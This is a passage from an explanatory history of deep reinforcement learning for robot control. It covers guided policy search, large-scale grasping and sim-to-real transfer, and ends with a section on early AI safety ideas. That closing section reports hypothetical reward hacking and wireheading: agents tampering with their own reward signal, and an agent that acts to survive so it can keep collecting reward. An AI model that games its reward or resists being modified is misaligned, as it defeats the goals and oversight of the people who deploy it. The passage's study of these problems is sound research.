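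The numbers in $k_t$ give the basic torques, and those in $K_t$ adjust them to the current state, so the controller can correct the arm when it drifts off course. The noise makes the robot try slightly different movements. The state $x_t$ includes the robot's joint angles and speeds and the position of the cube, which was known because the robot was holding the cube in its left hand.

To improve a controller, the program runs it on the robot and then fits a linear model for each time step, which predicts how a small change in torque changes the next state. With these models and a quadratic approximation of the cost function, it calculates better values for $K_t$ and $k_t$ using the *linear-quadratic regulator*, a standard method from control engineering. The calculation starts at the last time step and works back to the first, finding the value of each action from the value of the state it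 leads to. DQN's targets follow the same logic, but DQN has to learn its values from millions of examples instead of calculating them with a formula.

A linear model is reliable only near the movements the robot has just tried. The program therefore limits how much the new controller can differ from the old one, then runs the new controller and refits the model. It also pools data from different time steps and recent rounds, which reduces the number of attempts needed.

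These controllers learned quickly. In separate tests without the vision network, the PR2 learned to stack Lego blocks, thread rings onto a peg, attach wheels to a toy aeroplane and screw on several kinds of cap. Each controller needed 20 to 25 attempts and about ten minutes, including three or four minutes of robot movement.

But each controller works only close to the position it was trained for. A ring controller trained with the peg in a fixed place succeeded in all five trials when the researchers moved the peg 1 cm, and failed in all five when they moved it 2 cm.

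#### A network that has to work from images

While the local controllers practise, the camera records what the robot sees. Each moment becomes a training example, with the image and joint readings as the input and the torque the local controller would apply as the correct output. Training gives errors more weight at moments when a small deviation would make the robot perform much worse.

One network has to imitate all nine controllers without receiving the cube's position. Where two controllers would push the arm in different directions, the network can determine which one to follow only from the camera image, so it has to learn to locate the hole. Nobody marks the hole in any image during this training phase.

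#### Bringing the two into agreement

Plain imitation often fails. If the network makes a small mistake, the arm ends up in a position that isn't in the controllers' examples, so the network's next mistake may be larger. The controllers may also rely on information about the cube's exact position that the network cannot get from the image.

Guided policy search deals with this by making the controllers adapt to the network as well. Levine and colleagues write the problem as follows:

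$$\min_{p,\,\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_p[\ell(\tau)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad p(u_t\mid x_t)=\pi_\theta(u_t\mid x_t)\ \text{ for all } x_t,\,u_t,\,t$$

Here $p$ is the behaviour of the local controllers, $\pi_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $\tau$ is one attempt from start to finish, and $\ell(\tau)$ is the total cost of that attempt. The goal is to find the controllers with the lowest average cost, on the condition that the network would choose the same torques with the same probabilities in every state. If the condition holds, the network performs as well as the controllers.

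The condition covers infinitely many states, so the program enforces a weaker version, in which the controllers' average torques must match the network's at each time step. A further penalty discourages other differences. The group calls this simplification "quite drastic" but found it more stable than stricter versions.

A running correction $\lambda_t$ keeps track of the disagreement:

$$\lambda_t \leftarrow \lambda_t + 0.1\,\nu_t\left(\bar{u}_t^{\text{network}}-\bar{u}_t^{\text{controllers}}\right)$$

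The bars denote averages, and $\nu_t$ sets how heavily the program weights agreement at that moment. Suppose the controllers apply an average torque of 2.0 to one joint and the network applies 1.5. The difference is −0.5, so $\lambda_t$ falls. A lower $\lambda_t$ pushes the network towards more torque and the controllers towards less. If a gap remains after the next update, $\lambda_t$ falls again and both pushes grow stronger.

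A full round of training goes like this:

1. The robot makes several attempts, covering all the training positions.
2. The program uses the recordings to update its models of how the arm moves.
3. It alternates between training the network to match the controllers and adjusting the controllers to lower the cost while staying close to the network, updating $\lambda_t$ as it goes.

The coat hanger needed two rounds, the cube and the hammer three, and the bottle cap four.

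### How this differs from DQN

Both projects trained a convolutional network to act from images, but the networks learned from very different information:

| | DQN on Atari | Robot policy |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Game score, clipped to +1, 0 or −1 | Hand-written cost, mainly distance to a target |
| Output | One Q-value per joystick action | Seven joint torques |
| Training target | Reward plus the network's own estimate for the next state | Torques from the local controllers |
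| Extra information in training | Number of lives left | Exact position of the target object |
| Practice per task | 50 million decisions | At most 28,800 decisions |

DQN learns what to do by acting and seeing how the score changes. On the robot, local controllers find the behaviour and the network learns to copy it. The network therefore avoids DQN's most delicate problem, which is training on targets computed from its own value estimates. But it can only learn behaviour that a simple controller with full information can find first.

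"End-to-end" refers to the network, which turns camera images into motor torques. When a torque is wrong, training adjusts every layer, including the filters that process the image. The term does not describe the whole training process, which started with more than pixels and a score.

### Turning an image into points

The network takes a colour image of 240 by 240 pixels. Three convolutional layers turn it into 32 *response maps*, each 109 by 109, which show how strongly each learned feature appears at every place in the image.

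Networks that classify images often use *pooling*, which merges neighbouring responses and discards their exact positions, because an object's label doesn't depend on where it appears in the picture. A robot needs to know where things are, so the group left pooling out and used a *spatial softmax* to reduce each response map to a single point.

For response map $c$, let $a_{cij}$ be the response at grid position $(i,j)$. The softmax turns all the responses into shares that add up to 1:

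$$s_{cij}=\frac{e^{a_{cij}}}{\sum_{i',j'}e^{a_{ci'j'}}}$$

The network then uses these shares to take a weighted average of the positions:

$$f_{cx}=\sum_{i,j}s_{cij}\,x_{ij}\qquad f_{cy}=\sum_{i,j}s_{cij}\,y_{ij}$$

The values $x_{ij}$ and $y_{ij}$ are the coordinates of each place on the map. As an example, take a map with only nine places:

| | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
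| y = 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| y = 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The exponentials are 54.6 for the response of 4, 7.4 for the response of 2, and 1 for each of the seven zeros, for a total of 69.0. The strongest place therefore gets a share of 0.79, its neighbour 0.11, and each of the others about 0.014. The weighted average is the point (2.78, 2.00), which is close to the strongest response but shifted slightly towards the neighbour, so the network can represent positions between grid points.

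The exponential also suppresses weak distractions. If another object produced a response of 1 in the top left corner, the point would barely move, to (2.73, 1.98). If that object looked enough like the target to produce a response of 4, the point would move to (2.00, 1.56), between the two objects. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that the design assumes each feature appears exactly once in every image.

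The 32 maps contain about 380,000 numbers, and the softmax reduces them to 32 points, or 64 coordinates. The network combines these with the joint angles, the hand's position and their speeds, passes everything through two layers of 40 units, and outputs the torques. Connecting the maps directly to the first 40 units would have required about 15 million weights. With the softmax, the whole network has about 92,000 weights, 86,000 of them in the convolutional layers.

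To test this design, the group trained several networks to estimate the position of the shape-sorting cube. The one with the spatial softmax was off by 1.30 cm on average. Replacing the weighted average with an ordinary learned layer raised the error to 2.59 cm, and removing the softmax as well raised it to 4.75 cm. A more conventional network with pooling was off by 3.71 cm. Two standard methods of keeping the larger networks from memorising their training images brought no significant improvement. The comparison supports building position into the network's design when there are few images to learn from.

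### Three to four hours of training

Guided policy search could have trained the whole network from random weights, but the robot would have spent many rounds learning basic visual features. To reduce this work, the researchers took the first layer's filters from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also had the robot move the target object at random, recorded about 1,000 images along with the object's position, and trained the vision layers to predict that position. Finally, they trained the local controllers for 15 rounds before bringing in the image-based network.

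The robot's left arm usually held the object during this process, so the network could have learned to look at the arm and ignore the object. To prevent this, the researchers covered the arm with cloth. They later tested the cube policy with the cube standing on a table. The policy succeeded in 35 of 40 attempts, which suggests that it did not depend much on the arm.

Most of the robot's practice came before end-to-end training began:

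| Task | Attempts to train the controllers | Attempts during end-to-end training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat hanger | 120 | 36 | 156 |
| Shape-sorting cube | 90 | 81 | 171 |
| Toy hammer | 150 | 90 | 240 |
| Bottle cap | 180 | 108 | 288 |

Training took three to four hours per task, including 20 to 30 minutes to collect the 1,000 images. The robot spent only about 15 minutes attempting the task, and computation took up most of the rest.

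### Results on four tasks

The group trained a separate network for each task, with the same layers and settings. During training they varied the target's position by 10 to 20 cm in each direction. They also had the robot hold the coat hanger at two different angles and the hammer at three, and the network had to recognise the angle from the image.

They tested each network in three conditions:

- **Training positions:** the same target positions and grips as in training.
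- **New positions:** target positions that the robot had not trained on and, for the hammer, new grips as well.
- **Distractors:** training positions with a changed scene. The rack had clothes on it, the cube stood on a table, and clutter surrounded the bottle and the hammer's nail.

They also built two baselines to test whether training vision and control together helped. Both used vision layers trained only to predict the target's *pose* (its position and orientation). The *pose prediction* baseline passed the predicted pose to the control layers, much as a conventional robot does. The *pose features* baseline passed on the 32 points instead. It had the same layers as the end-to-end network, but its vision layers stopped learning before control training began.

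| Task | Test (attempts) | End-to-end | Pose features | Pose prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coat hanger | Training positions (18) | 100% | 88.9% | 55.6% |
| | New positions (24) | 100% | 87.5% | 58.3% |
| | Distractors (18) | 100% | 83.3% | 66.7% |
| Shape-sorting cube | Training positions (27) | 96.3% | 70.4% | 0% |
| | New positions (36) | 91.7% | 83.3% | 0% |
| | Distractors (40) | 87.5% | 40% | not reported |
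| Toy hammer | Training positions (45) | 91.1% | 62.2% | 8.9% |
| | New positions (60) | 86.7% | 75.0% | 18.3% |
| | Distractors (60) | 78.3% | 53.3% | not reported |
| Bottle cap | Training positions (27) | 88.9% | 55.6% | not reported |
| | New positions (12) | 83.3% | 58.3% | not reported |
| | Distractors (40) | 62.5% | 27.5% | not reported |

End-to-end training succeeded more often than the pose features baseline in all twelve comparisons. Some of the gaps are small. On the cube at new positions, the success rates were 91.7% and 83.3%, a difference of three attempts out of 36. Totals across the four tasks are less affected by a few attempts. At the training positions, the end-to-end networks succeeded in 93% of attempts and the baseline in 67%. At new positions the figures were 90% and 78%, and with distractors they were 79% and 47%.

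The zero success rates for pose prediction on the cube are weaker evidence for end-to-end training, though they look more dramatic. The predicted pose was off by about 1 cm and the block had only a few millimetres of clearance, so a controller that relied on the prediction would miss. On the coat hanger, which needs less accuracy, the same baseline succeeded more than half the time. A better vision system might have done better on the cube too, although the group points out that millimetre accuracy is hard even with calibrated cameras. Earlier work had found that the PR2's hand was about 2 cm off when it moved without visual feedback.

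The comparison with pose features is fairer because both networks had the same layers and the same pretraining. The main difference was whether the vision layers kept learning during control training.

End-to-end training also changed which points the network tracked, with more on the target object and the robot's arm and fewer on the background. In the bottle task, the pose network placed points only along the bottle's right edge, whereas the end-to-end network placed them on both sides, including one on the cap. The end-to-end network also ignored a second bottle in the background that was absent during training.

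This was good evidence that training for the task improves the features a network uses, but it was limited to four tasks on one robot, with the camera in a fixed place in each experiment. The distractor tests used only the training positions, so they did not show how well the robot would perform when both the position and the scene changed.

### "From scratch"

The Berkeley robot made the news in May 2015 under the name BRETT, short for Berkeley Robot for the Elimination of Tedious Tasks. Engadget (2015) reported that it could learn a task in 10 minutes if given the exact start and end positions, and in three hours if it had to learn those positions itself. The training software had the positions in both cases, though, and the extra hours went into training a network that could later do the task without them.

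Science Times' *A New Contender in Trial And Error* (2015) quotes Pieter Abbeel, one of the four researchers, who hoped that such techniques would let robots "learn complex tasks entirely from scratch". The robot had no demonstrations to copy and no ready-made movements for the tasks, but it did have a hand-written cost function, filters learned from ImageNet and, during training, the exact position of the target. Abbeel said there was still a long way to go before robots could learn to clean a house or sort laundry.

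### Limits on vision and training

The distractors in the tests stood apart from the target. When Levine and colleagues placed objects right next to the target or partly in front of it, or changed the background drastically, the policies tended to perform poorly. This is partly because the networks often relied on points that tracked a few distinctive spots, such as the left pole of the clothes rack or the left corners of the cube. An object that covers one of these spots can move the point elsewhere, and the control layers then receive a wrong position with nothing to mark it as wrong. The network also stored no information from earlier images, so it could not use a hidden object's previous position.

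The group suggested training in more varied scenes or artificially altering the training images. They recommended the method in its existing form for settings such as factories, where a robot repeats one task and its surroundings change only moderately. Ibarz and colleagues similarly concluded that the skills learned in the early laboratory work, including later experiments with other methods, held up poorly under realistic visual changes and worked only with the objects used in training.

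The other main limit was that training required the full state, which Levine and colleagues called "both a weakness and a strength". Knowing the target's position made learning so fast. That position is easy to get when the robot can hold the object or a person can put it in a marked place, but tracking an object that moves freely would require something like a motion-capture system. The robot also had to start repeatedly from the same positions, and Ibarz and colleagues note that the practice needed generally grows in proportion to the number of starting positions.

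Follow-up work relaxed some of these requirements. *Reset-Free Guided Policy Search* (Montgomery, Ajay and colleagues, 2016) trained policies from random starting states, so the robot no longer had to return to a fixed set of positions. *Path Integral Guided Policy Search* (2016) introduced new versions of the task in every round and taught robots to open doors and to pick up and place objects, though training began with demonstrations.

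Methods that learn without a model of the robot's movements don't need local controllers, but they need more practice. Ibarz and colleagues compare two experiments in stacking Lego blocks, in which the robot was given positions instead of images. Guided policy search's local controllers took about 10 minutes to learn the task, and a later model-free method took a little over two hours.

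## 2015–2016: learned policies meet other robots, cameras and simulators

In 2015 and 2016 several groups tried to take learned policies beyond the single robot and fixed camera of the PR2 experiments. Their experiments involved three different kinds of transfer, and success at one says little about the others:

- **To a new scene:** the robot and camera stay the same, but the objects, their positions or the background change. A group at Carnegie Mellon University tested this with unfamiliar objects, and so did Google.
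- **To a new body or camera:** the task stays the same, but the arm, the gripper or the camera differs from the one used in training. Google's robots differed slightly from one another, and a group at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) put a webcam between DQN and its game.
- **From simulation to reality:** the policy learns in a simulator and then controls a physical robot. QUT and DeepMind both tried this.

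### Fifty thousand grasps on one robot

In *Supersizing Self-supervision*, Pinto and Gupta (2015) argued that the Berkeley approach used far too little data. They thought a network with hundreds of thousands of weights, trained on a few hundred attempts, would inevitably memorise its examples and fail on unfamiliar objects. This slightly overstates the problem, since each PR2 attempt supplied 100 training examples, one per time step. But the Berkeley group had not tested unfamiliar objects.

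Pinto and Gupta left a Baxter, a two-armed research robot, to practise grasping objects on a cluttered table for 700 hours. The robot chose a random point near an object and a random angle, closed its gripper there and lifted. A force sensor recorded whether it was holding anything, so nobody had to label the results. Only about 8% of these random grasps succeeded.

From these attempts, a convolutional network learned to predict whether a grasp at the centre of a small image patch would work at each of 18 gripper angles. The robot then used the network to choose its grasps, which raised the success rate during data collection to 38%, and the new attempts became training data too. In the final tests, the robot picked up 66% of new objects and 73% of objects it had practised on. Some attempts failed because the object was too wide for the gripper, it slipped out, or the arm missed by a few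 millimetres, rather than because the network misjudged the grasp.

The small performance gap between new and familiar objects is good evidence of transfer to new objects, but the robot was tested with the same arm and camera it had trained with.

### Google's 800,000 grasps

Sergey Levine, who had led the PR2 work, applied the idea on a much larger scale at Google. Levine, Pastor and colleagues collected about 800,000 grasp attempts in two months, using 6 to 14 robot arms at a time (*Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*, 2016). Levine put the total at about 3,000 robot-hours in *Deep Learning for Robots* (2016).

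Google's network takes a camera image and a proposed movement of the gripper, and estimates the probability that making that movement and closing the fingers will pick something up. The program scores 64 proposed movements, generates new ones similar to the best six, and runs three rounds of this before the arm moves. It repeats the whole search two to five times a second, so the robot can correct its course if an object rolls away.

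Pinto and Gupta's robot instead chose a grasp from one image and carried it out without looking again. To measure what the corrections added, the Google group built a version that worked this way, with the same network design and training set. They also tested a hand-designed system that used a depth camera. The table gives failure rates on objects that were absent from training. In the first three columns the robot emptied a bin, and in the last it put each object back:

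| Method | First 10 attempts | First 20 | First 30 | 100 attempts, objects put back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random movements | 67.5% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 69% |
| Hand-designed system | 32.5% | 35.0% | 50.8% | 35% |
| One look, then move | 27.5% | 38.7% | 33.7% | 43% |
| Continuous correction | 10.0% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 20% |

Continuous correction led to about half as many failures as looking only once. The hand-designed system is a weaker comparison, because its camera was about a metre from the table and could not make out the small, flat objects left at the end. Many practical systems avoid this problem with a camera on the robot's wrist.

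More data helped too. A network trained on roughly the first eighth of the attempts failed in 47.5% of its first 30 grasps, compared with 36.7% for the first quarter, 25.0% for the first half and 17.5% for the full set. The larger sets also included later attempts, which were longer and succeeded more often because a better network was choosing the movements.

The robots also developed techniques that nobody had programmed. They gripped hard objects from both sides, but pushed one finger into the middle of a sponge or a paper tissue and pinched. Levine reports that they sometimes isolated one object from a group before grasping it. They could not plan these moves far ahead, because the network predicted only whether the current attempt would succeed. A push that made the next attempt easier counted as a failure if the gripper came up empty. Google's *Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning for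 Robotic Manipulation* (2018) gives separating clumped objects as an example of what the earlier work could not reason about, and uses a form of Q-learning instead.

#### How much the robots differed

The arms were all the same model, but their cameras sat at slightly different angles, and the lighting and bin position varied. Over the months, the gripper fingers also wore into visibly different shapes. The network received no measurements of the camera's position, so it had to infer from the image where the gripper was relative to the objects. This let one network control all the arms.

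This shows that the network tolerates small differences that were present in training. Levine and colleagues did not expect it to work on a substantially different robot. They also thought it unlikely to work on shelves, because every training attempt was on a flat surface.

*Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (Levine, Pastor Sampedro and colleagues, 2017), a later version of the same paper, added more than 900,000 grasp attempts on eight robots of another type. It found that combining data from both types made grasping more reliable. So data from one type of robot can help train another, which is a weaker result than a trained policy working on a robot it has never controlled.

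### From a simulated arm to a real one

Few laboratories could run 14 robots for two months. A simulator is far cheaper, and the QUT group used one for the DQN reaching experiment in *Towards Vision-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Motion Control*. The simulator drew a flat picture of a Baxter arm with three moving joints and a blue target. The network was the one from the 2015 Atari experiments. It chose from nine actions, three for each joint, which turned the joint slightly one way, turned it slightly the other way, or held it still.

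The agent received +1 when the hand moved closer to the target, −1 when it moved away and 0 otherwise. An attempt succeeded if the hand came within a generous 16 cm of the target.

The group trained five agents, each with one more source of variation than the last, and tested every agent under all five conditions. These are the success rates over 200 attempts, after 3 million training steps:

| Variation in training | Fixed start | + image noise | + random starting pose | + shifted picture | + altered arm lengths |
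|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed start) | 51.0% | 53.0% | 14.0% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| + image noise | 50.5% | 49.5% | 11.0% | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| + random starting pose | 32.0% | 34.5% | 36.0% | 22.5% | 14.0% |
| + shifted picture | 13.5% | 16.5% | 22.0% | 19.5% | 15.0% |
| + altered arm lengths | 13.0% | 16.5% | 20.0% | 16.5% | 19.0% |

Even inside the simulator, the first two agents coped with noise but mostly failed when the arm started in a different pose. The agent trained with random poses did worse once the image could shift, as it would if the camera moved. Training with every kind of variation gave more consistent results, but no success rate exceeded 20% at this stage.

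Longer training did not reliably help. The agent trained with image noise succeeded in 51.5% of attempts after 4 million steps but only 13.5% when training ended at about 6.3 million. The group suspected that the reward caused the decline, because it rewarded each step closer to the target but gave nothing extra for reaching it. An agent could therefore earn more reward without reaching the target more often. The group did not test this explanation, and instability in DQN's training could also have caused the decline.

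The group tested this agent on a real Baxter robot, using the version from 3 million training steps, which succeeded 49.5% of the time in simulation. They hung a white sheet behind the robot, set up a camera facing the arm, and cropped and masked the images to resemble the simulator's. The robot never reached the target, no matter how they adjusted the camera.

They then kept the physical robot but replaced the network's camera input with images the simulator drew from the robot's joint angles. The success rate returned to its level in simulation, so the failure had come from differences between the simulated and real images, not from the real arm's movements. The group could not tell whether the camera's position, the colours, distorted shapes or something else was responsible. Their proposed remedies included fine-tuning on the real robot and varying the simulated images more widely, a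 technique later called domain randomization.

### Breakout through a webcam

Tow, Shirazi and colleagues, in *A Robustness Analysis of Deep Q Networks*, isolated the effect of a camera by removing the robot arm from the problem. They trained DQN on Breakout in the usual way, then pointed a cheap webcam at a monitor and gave the network the webcam's view. The game itself did not change. They trained a second agent on screens with blur, random black and white specks, and varying brightness. The average scores were:

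| Training screens | Clean screen | Simulated noise | Webcam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 284.4 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| With noise | 29.6 | 29.4 | 10.7 |

When the standard agent saw the game through the webcam, its median score was zero, compared with 1.7 for random play, so it had lost practically all its skill. Adding 0.1 to every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, also reduced it to chance.

Training with noise made the second agent more robust, and it kept 36% of its score with the webcam. But on a clean screen it scored only about a tenth as much as the standard agent. Tow and colleagues attribute part of this gap to training time, because the standard agent had just discovered the tunnel behind the bricks and the second agent had not yet.

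Agents that tolerated one kind of noise often did not tolerate others. An agent trained on blurred screens even did badly on sharp ones, which are easier for a person to see, because it had adapted to the images in its training data.

### A few real images

The QUT group returned to the reaching task in 2016. In *Modular Deep Q Networks for Sim-to-real Transfer of Visuo-motor Policies*, Zhang, Leitner and colleagues divided the network in two. The vision part reduces an image to the target's two coordinates and the arm's three joint angles. The control part chooses an action from those five numbers.

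This division let the group correct the vision with real images while the control part learned entirely in simulation. They collected 1,418 images of the real arm, with known joint angles, and drew targets into them. In 20 attempts per version on the real robot, the median distance from the target was:

- 41.8 cm with vision trained only in simulation;
- 4.6 cm after further vision training on a mixture of real and simulated images;
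- 3.7 cm after training both parts together;
- 3.2 cm when the control part received the exact positions.

The first two versions used the same control part, so the large improvement came from the real images. Training both parts together then improved performance further, as it had on the PR2, but only when the training still penalised errors in the five numbers. Training with the task's error signal alone made performance worse.

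The vision system remained sensitive to the camera's position. It also had no way to signal a problem. With no target in view, it gave a constant, incorrect position, and with two targets, it gave a mixture of both positions.

### Progressive networks

The usual way to reuse a trained network is *fine-tuning*, which continues training the same weights on a new task. This can overwrite what the network learned before. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, a DeepMind paper, proposed freezing the first network and placing a new one, called a column, beside it. Each layer of the new column receives the output of its own previous layer and that of the old column's:

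$$h_i^{(2)} = f\left(W_i^{(2)}h_{i-1}^{(2)} + U_i^{(2:1)}h_{i-1}^{(1)}\right)$$

Here $h_i^{(2)}$ is the output of layer $i$ in the new column, $h_{i-1}^{(1)}$ is the output of layer $i-1$ in the frozen column, and $f$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and $U$. $U$ can pass on useful features from the frozen column, and training can shrink the weights on the others towards zero. The frozen column never changes, so the network keeps the first skill.

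The group first tried this on games. They measured the average score over all of training as a percentage of the score for a network trained from scratch. On altered versions of Pong, such as mirrored or recoloured ones, the median was 169% for two columns and 160% for fine-tuning the whole network. When the picture was mirrored left to right, the new column reused the old visual filters but had to relearn most of what to do with them.

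Transfer between different Atari games was much weaker, with medians of 112% for two columns and 110% for fine-tuning. Progressive networks helped on eight of twelve new games, but on two the old features slowed learning. The network also keeps growing, since every task adds another column, and somebody has to tell the program which column to use.

In *Sim-to-Real Robot Learning from Pixels with Progressive Nets*, Rusu, Večerík and colleagues (2016) then applied the method to a Jaco, an arm with six joints and three fingers. The agent had to reach a target placed anywhere in a 40 by 30 cm area. It earned a point for every step its palm spent within 10 cm of the target, and a good agent averaged more than 30 points per attempt of up to 50 steps.

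The first column trained in simulation for about 50 million steps, which took a day on a computing cluster. The group calculated that the same training would take 53 days on the real robot. It would have taken closer to 140 days at the pace of their actual robot runs, which covered about 60,000 steps in four hours.

They then added a small second column and trained it on the real arm. Its output layer started with the first column's weights, so the robot began with the policy learned in simulation and had some chance of earning a reward. After about four hours it reached 34 points. Fine-tuning the network trained in simulation scored lower, and networks that started from random weights earned nothing in the same time.

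The second column could serve as a starting point for other tasks. In another experiment, a motorised pulley moved the target across the table. An agent that went straight from simulation to the moving target needed about four hours on the robot, while one that had first practised on the real arm with a still target followed the moving one almost immediately.

These results show that simulation can replace most, but not all, of a robot's practice, at least for a simple reaching task. The real arm still needed rewards to learn from. Software supplied them by tracking the coloured target, and a person moved the target after every third attempt.

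## 2014–2016: what AI safety researchers took from these results

DeepMind and the Berkeley group wrote mainly about scores, success rates and data. A much smaller group of researchers had been writing for years about what might go wrong if such agents became far more capable. Most of their main ideas are older than DQN, and their publications from 2014 to 2016 rarely mention Atari, even though DQN was the first widely known agent to learn many different games from the screen and a reward.

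### Agents that control their own reward

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what an ideal RL agent would do if it could alter its own inputs. They started from AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans perfectly and considers every environment a computer could simulate. No computer can run AIXI, and they trained no agents.

A *delusion box* is a hypothetical device that sits between an agent and the world and changes the agent's observations in any way the agent chooses. A reinforcement learning agent's reward is one of those observations, so the agent can set the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step.

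Whether it does so depends on how confident it is that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to that, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Ignoring it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, because in a world without a box the agent might earn the full reward of 1 by ordinary means. The agent will therefore use the box once

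$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 from ordinary behaviour switches to the box when $P$ passes about 0.67. If it expects 0.9, the threshold rises to 0.91.

Ring and Orseau argued that an agent pursuing a fixed goal would also use the box, as would one designed to predict its inputs. Only an agent designed to seek new knowledge would avoid it, because the box hides the world it is meant to learn about. In a further case, where the environment could also rewrite the agent's program, the RL agent behaved exactly like an agent whose only aim was to survive, since it had to stay intact to keep its reward. They showed this only for a simplified case.

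Others had made similar arguments. An entry on the discussion site LessWrong credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with an earlier one about AIXI. In April 2013, eight months before DeepMind's first Atari paper, Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* compared the delusion box to a 1954 experiment in which rats pressed a bar to send current into the reward centre of their own brains. The term *wireheading* comes from that experiment.

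The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought arguments about the danger of giving machines the wrong goal to a wide audience. In his best-known example, a machine told to make paperclips turns the whole planet into paperclips. The book came out after DeepMind's first Atari results, but this argument does not depend on them because it assumes only a very capable system and a goal that is slightly wrong.

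### The ethics board and the open letter

The earliest reported safety measure connected with DeepMind was part of its sale to Google. In January 2014, The Information, citing two people familiar with the deal, reported that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board to prevent abuse of the technology. Three years later, The Guardian wrote that senior DeepMind staff had confirmed that the board existed, but that the company would not say who was on it or whether it had ever officially met.

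The Atari work may have helped bring about the sale, and so may have contributed indirectly to the board's creation. But the board's reported purpose was to prevent people from abusing the technology, which is a different problem from an agent misbehaving when everyone means well.

A year later, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks to humanity, held a conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". All three founders of DeepMind signed it, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement by CSER, a Cambridge research centre. One of the founders, Shane Legg, was a co-author of the *Nature* paper on DQN. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, reported that Elon Musk then gave $10 million for research grants.

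The Future of Life Institute's letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) lists recent AI successes in speech recognition, image classification, autonomous vehicles, machine translation, legged locomotion and question answering. It does not mention game playing, although the results on seven Atari games had been public for a year.

A longer document went with it, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015). It warns that sophisticated RL agents may try to "manipulate or directly control their reward signals", citing Bostrom's book rather than an experiment. In its example of a badly written goal, from a 2010 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, a robot vacuum cleaner that has to clean up as much dirt as possible keeps dumping out its dirt and cleaning it up again.

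Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had commented on the document, so the drafters had at least one adviser who knew the Atari work well. The document came out a month before the *Nature* paper, but the revised version that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) published under the same title does not cite DQN either. Legg's signature on the letter is good evidence that one of DQN's creators took the risks of AI seriously, but it does not show that the Atari results were his reason.

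### Stuart Russell on the Atari agent

Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, discussed DQN in detail in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). He was impressed, saying, "If your newborn baby did that you would think it was possessed." But he thought DQN had a basic limitation, which was that it could not look far enough ahead because it had only individual joystick moves to work with. A person who needs to get through a locked door, by comparison, thinks of fetching the key as a single step. Russell thought that if researchers solved this and one or two similar problems, there might be no major obstacle left before human-level AI.

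He also used DQN to explain wireheading. He said it would be fairly easy to prove that DQN could never change its goal of raising the score. To wirehead, DQN would have to get into the console and alter the mechanism that produces the score, but it has no robot arm to do this with. A machine that acts in the physical world might be able to do it, and proving that it never would is much harder.

Russell's preferred remedy was *inverse reinforcement learning*. DQN is given a score and searches for behaviour that raises it, whereas inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and infers the score that the behaviour seems to maximise. A household robot that sees its owner grind beans every morning should conclude that the owner values coffee.

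DQN learned from a reward it was given, which gave Russell a vivid contrast with inverse reinforcement learning, where a system infers the reward from behavior. But he had proposed that approach in 1998, and his textbook had asked what would happen if AI succeeded ever since its first edition in the 1990s. DQN seems to have had less effect on what he thought the problem was than on how soon he thought it might matter.

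### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, tried to turn such concerns into experiments that researchers could run on existing systems. The six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They defined an accident as a case where designers had a certain task in mind, but the system they built and deployed for it produced harmful and unexpected results. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

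| Problem | What the robot might do | Main support offered |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because this lets it clean faster | Thought experiments |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its vision so that it sees no mess | Theory and a few real cases |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away someone's phone because it cannot ask about every object | Thought experiments and proposed tests |
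| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet | Earlier research, including work on robot helicopters |
| Distributional shift | Use methods it learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous | Errors of real speech recognition systems |

In the first two problems, the designer has written down the wrong goal. In the third, the goal is right but takes too much effort to check often. In the last two, the goal is right but the system acts dangerously while it learns, or learns from the wrong data.

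The side effects problem shows why simple fixes may fail. If designers penalise every change from the room's original state, the robot will also try to stop other people from changing anything. Comparing the room with how it would be if the robot had done nothing is better, but "doing nothing" can be harmful if the robot is carrying a heavy box.

The evidence was firmest for distributional shift. Some of the authors had seen speech recognisers trained on clear recordings fail on noisy ones while still assigning high confidence to their answers. The authors wanted systems to perform well on unfamiliar data and to detect when they were performing badly.

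As an example of reward hacking, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described an attempt to design a timekeeping circuit by simulated evolution, which instead produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. The paper also said, without a reference, that modern RL agents already exploited glitches to win video games, and it called work on the problem so far predominantly theoretical. OpenAI's boat-racing agent, which collected points without finishing the race, became the standard example only after the paper appeared.

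*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the original paper's five problem definitions with real cases and looked for what the framework did not adequately address. This was a reasonable check, since the original paper's main example was an imaginary cleaning robot.

#### Where Atari and robots come in

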